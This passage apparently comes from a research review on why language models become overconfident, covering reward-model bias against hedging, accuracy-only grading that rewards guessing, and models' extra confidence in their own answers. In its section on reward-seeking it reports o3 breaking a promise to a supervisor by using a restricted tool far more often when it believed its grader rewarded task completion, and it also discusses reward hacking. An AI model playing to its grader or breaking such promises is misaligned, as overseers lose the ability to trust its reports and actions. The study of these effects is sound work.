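| 0.05 | 25 | 2% |

Raters who preferred plain answers by only 54 to 46 could therefore end up with a model that almost never hedges, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores higher, and even a small advantage has a large effect when the penalty is weak.

Suppose this model had been wrong half the time, and had hedged half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. It would hedge about 4% of its wrong answers and fewer than 0.5% of its right ones at a β of 0.05. The few remaining hedges would still be a good sign of error, but 96% of wrong answers would carry no warning. This looks like an error of report, since the model still separates its better answers from its worse ones but rarely expresses the difference.

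Real training only approximates the formula, and the example assumes that a hedge lowers every answer's score by the same 0.16. Shapira and colleagues, who studied agreement with users' false beliefs rather than hedging, show that the average gap in reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when tuning is gentle. Under stronger tuning, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest, so hedging could even become more common if the highest-scoring replies happened to contain hedges. They also point out that tuning amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one.

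The example also assumes that the reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly, but real reward models can exaggerate them. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model whose training data included the four sets they had searched. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that stressed certainty, and −1.86 for hedged openings. Taken at face value, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, although they had only slightly preferred plain replies. The scores may overstate the bias, since the researchers scored phrases such as "I think it's" with no answer after them.

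Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found similar exaggeration with other traits. When only one of two replies in the training data used jargon, raters chose that reply 54.4% of the time. The researchers then took reward models trained on this data and tested them on pairs of replies rewritten to differ mainly in jargon. The models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Across five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred averaged 0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

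The five traits included vagueness but not hedging, and the reward models favored vague answers considerably more than people did. A language model could therefore learn to avoid both saying "I'm not sure" and saying anything specific enough to be wrong. That would hide its errors without improving its calibration.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models also give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of good and bad replies from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They added a random confidence figure to each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table gives their results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant tuned directly on preferences that can also score replies.

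| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same good reply twice: picked the high-confidence copy | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad reply twice: picked the high-confidence copy | 87% | 59% |
| Good reply against bad, no confidence figures: picked the bad one | 8% | 25% |
| Good reply with low confidence against bad reply with high: picked the bad one | 59% | 36% |

Confidence figures alone made ArmoRM wrong more often than right. Raters may not have directly caused this, though. Leng and colleagues note that preference data seldom includes stated confidence, so these models can't have learned much from raters who marked down low figures. The models may have generalized from a dislike of verbal hedges. They may also have learned from ordinary text that a high number beside something usually means it is good, which would be imitation.

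Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and the older open model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. Each answer came in a plain version and in one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

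The two versions of a wrong answer differed only in the hedge, so quality can't explain that preference. Fein and colleagues argue that a capable reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. By this standard, marking down a hedge is a mistake only if the answer is wrong, or if the penalty is so large that a hedged correct answer ranks below a wrong one.

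In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which the preferred replies contained more hedges. The correlation between how much more a reply hedged and how far it outscored the alternative rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred replies were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so the model could have learned from those differences too. Still, the result suggests that how reward models score hedging depends at least partly on the examples developers train them on.

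### Effects on the tuned assistant

A reward model's bias against hedging matters only if the assistant learns it. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the base model and the dialogue-tuned model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version tuned on human preferences expressed certainty more often. The base and tuned versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. These results count against the imitation account, because the models trained only to predict text hedged more. But the versions may have differed in more than preference tuning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

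Leng and colleagues ran a more controlled test by starting from the same dialogue-tuned model each time. They report that ordinary preference tuning worsened calibration, but their figures are mixed. Across two models, six question sets and two ways of asking, the expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence fell in 13 of 24 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose.

Stronger evidence comes from a version in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence figure, so that the uncorrected reward model had figures to score. Llama 3 8B had a higher ECE after preference tuning than before it in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the other model, Mistral 7B, did in 6 of 12. A reward model's bias toward high figures therefore seems to do most harm when the assistant gives figures during training. Assistants use phrases like "I think" and "probably" in ordinary replies,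 so a bias against verbal hedges has many more chances to affect them.

### Seeking approval and being selected for it

Raters who don't check an answer can reward confidence that accuracy doesn't justify, much as group members did in the 2012 status experiments.

A person may exaggerate to win approval, but a model can end up sounding sure without any such aim. During training, the model writes many replies, and those without hedges score slightly higher and become more likely. This process doesn't require the model to represent a rater or expect a reward. People can pick up habits this way too. A junior analyst whose tentative remarks are ignored in every meeting may stop making them without deciding to.

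Some models do seem to have learned about what grades them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who want another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

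grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate when users like it and the grader doesn't)

If the copies used the style in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model with a fixed habit would write the same way in both cases, so its gap would be zero. Setting the grader's preference against the users' also helps rule out that the model just assumes users want whatever the grader wants.

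Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

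| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version acted much more like a person playing to an audience, which narrows the difference between people and models. But this doesn't show that the model wants approval in the way a person might, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both a model whose goal is the grader's approval and one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

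It also isn't evidence about hedging, because the tests covered coding style and honesty, and the documents mostly described automated graders, not human raters who prefer plain answers. Reward-seeking needn't lead to overconfidence either, since a model that predicts its grader will check probabilities can earn more reward by reporting accurate ones.

The same design could test whether overconfidence is a habit or a response to an expected grader. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward firm answers while users want honest probabilities, teach another copy the reverse, and ask both the same questions. If the two copies reported nearly the same confidence, overconfidence would look like a habit that training had selected. A large difference would suggest the model was adjusting its confidence to suit the grader.

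### Changing the audience

If an audience rewards confidence, one remedy is to change what it rewards. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgment makes people more self-critical only under certain conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable. The audience should be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how people reached their judgment. Its views should also be unknown, because people tend to move toward what they know the audience thinks.

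An ordinary reward model fails most of these conditions. It can be poor at assessing accuracy, and over many attempts the language model in effect learns what the reward model scores highly, including unhedged answers if it favors them.

Zhou and colleagues ran a game that suggests how an audience might behave if it could check a system's record. In each of 50 rounds, players saw a trivia question with an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. They saw their result after every round. When the AI was confident only about right answers, players soon relied on nearly all its confident answers and almost none of its hedged ones.

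In another version, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players still relied on 73% of those wrong answers. They made good choices in 86% of the later rounds, when the AI's confidence was reliable again, compared with 98% for players whose AI had started out underconfident. So overconfidence had a downside when players got feedback, but the feedback didn't stop them from being misled at first. Each version had only 25 players. Unlike these players, raters who judge a single pair of replies usually see no track record.

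The most direct counterpart of accountability is to give raters better instructions or the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to recognize their bias against uncertainty, and Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, more examples and more knowledgeable raters. Neither group tested whether this would produce a better calibrated assistant. Giving raters the correct answer seems more promising than telling them to value hedges, because they could then favor hedging when an answer is wrong and plain statements when it is right. But it would cost more and wouldn't work for questions nobody can answer reliably.

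Instructions may also fail because some raters have no stable preference to correct. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the least consistent raters from data on harmful content reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have firmer preferences when one reply is clearly better, but a preference as slight as 46 to 54 could still come partly from raters who would choose differently the next day. Developers should therefore repeat some comparisons before training a model on the results.

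More hedging helps only if it falls on the wrong answers, as with doubt in training text. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged all of an AI system's wrong statements and no others, and users' acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, it marked 29 wrong statements but also 13 right ones, and acceptance didn't change significantly. The samples were small, so the system's own hedges may have had an effect that the study couldn't detect.

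### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also correct the reward model without changing the raters. In one of their two methods, Leng and colleagues trained it further so that high confidence would raise the score of good replies and lower the score of bad ones. The reward model for Llama 3 8B gave high confidence the higher score on 94% of bad replies before this training and 38% after. The share also fell for good replies, from 97% to 64%. The reward model distinguished good replies from bad ones about as well as before.

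Their other method keeps the reward model and adjusts its scores during tuning. A reply first gets a score *r* without its confidence figure. If *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, then

adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

A reply that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 points if it states 90% confidence. A reply that scores one point below the average loses 0.8 points if it states 90% confidence, but gains 0.6 if it states 20%. The table shows how both corrections affected Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning first. Arena-Hard is a separate test of general helpfulness on 500 technical requests.

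| Version | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% | 10.0 |
| Ordinary preference tuning | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% | 14.6 |
| Confidence requested, reward uncorrected | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% | 13.4 |
| Corrected reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% | 14.1 |
| Adjusted scores | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77% | 13.7 |

Both corrections cut ECE and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. They brought the assistant's average confidence closer to its accuracy, but AUROC was no higher than before preference tuning, so its confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When the assistant had to answer grade-school math problems without reasoning, it got about 10% right, and its ECE was 0.80 even with adjusted scores.

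Both methods judge a reply by preference data or by the reward model's own score, without checking whether the reply is true, so an assertive wrong answer that fools raters could still earn a bonus for high confidence. Skipping that check makes the methods easy to apply, but it also means they can't correct the errors that Hosking and colleagues found raters missing.

Fein and colleagues reduce a reward model's bias against hedged answers without retraining it. They average the model's internal activity separately over hedged and plain answers, take the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. All five reward models then penalized hedges less. They scored plain answers higher on questions they could already judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong, so they had some information about which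 answers were correct that the bias had obscured. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

When the same method targets stated confidence, the result depends on the strength of the correction. For one reward model, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength, but vanished when the researchers increased the correction by half. For the best-calibrated reward model, full strength cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Developers would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues didn't train assistants with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much the correction would reduce overconfidence in the replies users see.

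Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs of replies in which the one with an unwanted trait was ranked lower. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with almost no loss in general performance, but it rose slightly for two of the five traits because the retraining overcorrected. Developers could try the same with hedging by adding pairs that rank a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one. They would also need pairs that rank an unhedged right answer above a hedged right one, or the assistant might learn to hedge everything.

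All these corrections act during training. Telling a trained assistant that an expert will check its answer is much closer to the accountability that people face. But if the assistant's firm tone is only a habit, it isn't seeking approval, so the warning gives it no reason to hedge. A reward-seeking model might lower its confidence, though perhaps only while it believed someone was checking.

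## Grading and reinforcement learning that give no credit for doubt

Human raters may mark down a hedged answer, but a program that checks answers against a key ignores the hedge. It gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and it usually scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a mistake.

Grading that gives no credit for doubt could have three effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about whether Rome or New York is farther north. It may answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Training may raise the probability it assigns to its answer from 60% to nearly 100%. It may also write that it is 95% sure, because its reward doesn't depend on that figure. A change in grading can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

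### Why guessing never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking a hard exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0. A student whose answer has probability p of being right expects p points from answering and none from leaving a blank, so she should answer even if p is 1%. Whatever she believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so "I don't know" is never her best response. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is clearest for multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

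Such grading also favors false precision. If a question asks for a date, "September 30" might earn a point, while "sometime in autumn" can't.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

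Benchmarks can influence a model even if it never trains on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and which version to release. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a more direct effect. On math problems, for example, training rewards only replies with the right number, so declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows how many points each model would score per 100 questions if it lost a point for every error.

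| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

The exam argument explains why models answer when they are unsure, but a model can do this without being overconfident. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1 in 365, yet any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text sets a minimum for the model's error rate. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it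 to say "I don't know" instead, but accuracy-based grading discourages this.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If the model had put most of its probability on one date, it would probably have repeated that date. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have had no warning that it was a guess.

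### Penalties for wrong answers

An exam can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Suppose the examiner wants answers only from students who are more than a fraction t sure. If she deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

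| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and deducting nothing for errors would lead to the same choices, and Kalai and colleagues consider this version easier to understand.

Several exams for people penalize wrong answers, or used to, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the SAT. Their instructions state the penalty, so students can decide when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question given to a model. They want developers to change existing benchmarks, because one new test that rewards caution won't outweigh many that reward guessing.

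The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. The penalty also doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. If the penalty is set so that a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, the model should answer at both 76% and 99%, and it loses nothing by calling both answers certain.

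### Telling models the rule

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four models released in 2025, with and without a statement of the scoring rule. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives accuracy when the question didn't mention scoring, then the average score when an error lost the model 1 point.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, rule unstated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with check |
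|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With the penalty, the check improved every model's score.

Stating the rule helped by itself, and the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A student who judged her chances accurately could avoid this. The models must have misjudged their chances or kept answering out of habit. A missing incentive to abstain can't be the whole explanation, because these questions stated the penalty.

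*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) raises a related objection: Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented answers but don't separate them experimentally. A model may invent an answer because training rewarded answering, or because it can't retrieve the fact. The study compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. A model should be about equally unable to answer either kind, but honest replies to the two would differ.

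Some evaluations now penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer and so favors answering only when confidence is above 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which raises the threshold to 80%. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so it measures their default behavior. That matters because users rarely state a threshold, but it also means the products can't adjust to the penalty.

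### How reward concentrates probability

Training can also change the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. *Know When You're Wrong* contrasts text prediction, which trains a model to match the frequencies in its training data, with reinforcement learning, which shifts probability toward answers that earn more reward.

Suppose a model has to say which of two cities is farther north, and its only clue is which one is colder. The colder city is farther north in 60% of such questions. Let q be the probability that the model names the colder city.

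If the model learns to predict the correct answers as text, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.6. If it earns 1 point for each right answer, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1.

| Training | Probability of naming the colder city | Accuracy | Average probability of the answers it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 60% | 52% | 52% |
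| Reward for right answers | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The second model gets more answers right because it always follows the clue, instead of following it 60% of the time. But its token probability now shows only which answer it will give, not how likely that answer is to be right. Read as confidence, the probability is 40 points too high, because it is 100% and the answer is right 60% of the time.

As in preference tuning, a penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the effect. Under the same formula, with a penalty strength of 0.1, training would raise the probability of naming the colder city from 60% to 92% instead of 100%.

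Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write the general objective for one question as

J = sum of π(y) over all correct responses y

where π(y) is the model's probability of producing the complete response y. They conclude that, without a term that keeps responses varied, the best solution puts all the probability on one correct response. This overstates the result slightly. If two correct responses each had a probability of 50%, J would also be 1. The objective requires only that wrong responses have no probability, which causes no overconfidence on the training questions themselves. The trouble comes on similar new questions, where the model may be just as certain of an answer that is wrong.

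Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each problem. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. It also became more overconfident, as a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only excess confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These figures may not measure the concentration in their proof, because the probability of a complete solution is a product over hundreds of tokens and would normally be far below 0.88.

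In *Know When You're Wrong*, researchers asked Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, whether its answers to trivia questions were correct, and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The probabilities were concentrated at the extremes, with only about 6% of answers between 10% and 90%. After further training on good examples, about 82% were in that range.

With more reinforcement learning instead, the model's confidence on trivia still jumped from low to high, but the jump moved to where its accuracy was near 50%. This fits the two-city example if the only options are "Yes" and "No", because "Yes" earns more reward on average whenever the trivia answer is more likely right than wrong.

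However, that extra training didn't worsen average calibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.135, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The experiment can't show how much the model's first round of reinforcement learning had already changed its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a before-and-after comparison for GPT-4, whose probabilities over multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. But GPT-4's training included human feedback, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

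Penalizing errors wouldn't stop a model from concentrating its probability on one response. With penalties, "I don't know" can become the best response, but the model still maximizes its score by putting all its probability on whichever response has the highest expected score.

### Stated confidence that no reward touches

If a model's reward depends only on its answer, it earns the same reward whether it writes "60%" or "95%", so the reward does not directly push its stated confidence up or down. Training could still change that confidence indirectly, since the same internal numbers produce both the answer and the confidence, but overconfidence that the model learned from human text or raters can easily remain. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a model with an expected calibration error of 0.318, many of whose wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. A reward for correctness gives those errors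 the same score as wrong answers with low confidence.

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested what happens when the reward does depend on the figure. (This is a different group from the one behind *BaseCal*.) Their models answered each question and stated a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of the rewards combines correctness with the Brier score:

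right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

The paper compares eight rewards that differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The table shows four of them, calculated for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Reward | Expected reward at 60% confidence | Expected reward at 95% confidence | Cost of exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
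| Brier-type | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.48 |

These rewards are related to the exam penalties. Suppose a model takes one exam for every threshold t between 0 and 1, and answers only where t is below its stated confidence c. If all the exams count equally, its average score is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid. If each exam has a weight of 2(1 − t), so that lenient exams count for more, the result is the Brier-type reward. The model has a reason to report its exact confidence only when it is scored across the whole range of thresholds, because a single exam checks only whether its confidence is above one of them.

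Tan and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents. The harder version had two documents missing. They trained Qwen 2.5 on all four sets, Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K and the harder HotpotQA, and Gemma only on the harder HotpotQA.

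On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 was most overconfident when rewarded only for correctness. It was slightly less overconfident with Overconfidence-1000, which barely penalizes exaggeration, and close to calibrated with the Brier-type reward and the hybrid. The other models and question sets showed similar trends, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K, where many replies were in an invalid format.

Each comparison began with the same model and questions and changed only the reward, which is good evidence that the reward caused the differences in overconfidence. Accuracy doesn't explain these differences, because Qwen 2.5's accuracy with the Brier-type reward stayed within about 2 points of its accuracy with the correctness-only reward at every level of difficulty.

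The experiment doesn't show that rewarding correctness created the overconfidence. According to Tan and colleagues' analysis, that reward favors neither high nor low stated confidence, so it may just have failed to remove overconfidence the models already had. The experiment also tested small models on questions whose answers are either right or wrong, and the researchers warn that grading errors and unstable training could affect the results. Some other rewards for calibration have serious side effects, and even the hybrid reward cut Qwen 2.5's accuracy on the easier DeepMath-103K problems from 53% to 33%.

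### Whether a model knows it is guessing

A student who guesses because a blank earns nothing can still know that she is guessing, and can say so after the exam. In the two-city example, she would name the colder city every time and still put her chance of being right at 60%. A model's token probability can't record both its choice and its doubt, so the doubt would have to be recorded elsewhere, in an internal signal or in its stated confidence.

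GPT-5-mini seems to have kept such a distinction. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given by default, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. The results for o4-mini are less informative because it answered nearly everything with or without the instruction.

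Reinforcement learning can also preserve a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the model's AUROC, a measure of this ability, was 0.806 before the extra reinforcement learning and 0.809 after. But a model can rank its answers fairly well and still rarely express intermediate levels of doubt. When the original Qwen3 4B was set to look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased lookups only from 25% of questions to 31%. With further training on good examples, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%.

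A more direct test would ask a model the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, measuring both its stated confidence and how well a probe of its internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones. If only the stated confidence became less accurate, the model would resemble the student who knows she is guessing. If the probe also became less accurate, the training would have damaged the model's internal information about which answers are right.

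### Why an appeal to humility may not last

If grading causes the guessing, asking a model to be humble doesn't remove the cause. Developers could train it to say "I don't know" more often, but its accuracy would probably fall, as it did when the four models checked their answers. Developers would then have a reason to release a version that guesses. More reinforcement learning on correct answers would also reward the guesses that this training had discouraged. If training and benchmarks both deduct points for errors, they both reward abstaining when the chance of being right is low.

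A scoring rule is also more precise than an appeal to humility. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, one can calculate whether a 60% chance of being right is good enough to answer, which "be careful" leaves open. But a penalty that is only stated in a prompt is never applied to the model, so it can work only if the model has learned to follow such rules. *I-CALM* (2026) also tries to encourage abstention on factual questions without retraining the model.

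Appeals to caution can have some effect within a conversation. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), prompts that praised caution reduced confident errors by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and modestly improved its accuracy when it reasoned at length. Prompts that praised competence increased confident errors. This resembles the effect of telling a model to act as a layman or an expert. The evidence comes from one model, and because the researchers changed only the prompt, it can't show whether the added caution would last through further training that rewards only right answers.

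## Extra confidence in one's own answer, and the remedy of a second look

A person who has said that New York is farther north than Rome may be surer of that answer than if a stranger had given it. Language models do something similar, and it looks more like ego than anything else they do. Researchers can study the effect more cleanly in models than in people because a chat format labels each message as the user's or the assistant's (the model's role). An experimenter can therefore switch the label on an answer, which wouldn't work on a person who remembers what she said.

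### The same answer under two labels

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran this experiment on the six tuned models they had compared with base models. They showed each MMLU question with one of its options as the answer, either in the assistant's message or in the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was right. They measured confidence by the probability of "true", by the stated percentage, and by having the model choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were when the answer appeared as their own.

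| Questions and models | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options, same models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Grade-school math, same models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions, same models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. When models stated their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, labeling the answer as the assistant's raised it by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

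On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it wouldn't have picked. The model was still more confident in these answers than when they were labeled as the user's. Since only one option can be right, confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 198% and 315% under the assistant's label, and to between 135% and 243% under the user's. Changing the label therefore removed some of the overconfidence, but much of it remained.

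The wording may account for part of the effect. When the researchers asked for a percentage, they wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so both the wording and the position of the answer indicated whose it was.

It's also unclear how much the lower confidence figures help in deciding which answers to doubt. For stated percentages on MMLU, average confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) both fell by about 0.18. Both would fall equally if the figures had been too high throughout, whether the reduction fell on wrong answers or on all answers alike. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted right and wrong answers separately, they generally saw no clear difference, although some wrong answers got close to 0% when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

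### Debates that both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. One side has to lose, so the bets should average 50 across the two sides. In three other versions of the experiment, each model debated a copy of itself.

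| Opponent | Average bet after opening | Average bet after closing | Debates where both sides ended at 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| A copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| A copy, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

Debates are a useful test because they can reveal overconfidence without an answer key. If two copies of one model debate each other and each estimates its chance of winning at 75%, at least one estimate is too high, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%.

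Bets rose as the debate went on, even though each side was reading its opponent's arguments. They may have risen because each model bet after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's speech from the same round, so it always saw one more speech for its own side. A careful debater would allow for the missing speech, but a model that overlooks ways it could be wrong unless they are in the text it is given would fail to do so, even if it had no attachment to its own side.

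Prasad and Nguyen also compare their models with college debaters from an earlier study, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for models facing other models. People evidently overrate their side in a debate too, though they may do it for other reasons.

Comparing public and private bets provides a small test of whether reputation is a motive. Someone who wanted to impress or intimidate an opponent should bet higher when the opponent can see the bet, but the models' opening bets were practically the same in public and in private.

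### Holding on to an answer and giving in to criticism

Users complain that chatbots stick to wrong answers, and also that they abandon their answers as soon as anyone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, reproduced both behaviors in one experiment. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice that agreed, disagreed or was blank, and that was said to come from another model with a stated accuracy. When it gave its final answer, its first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".

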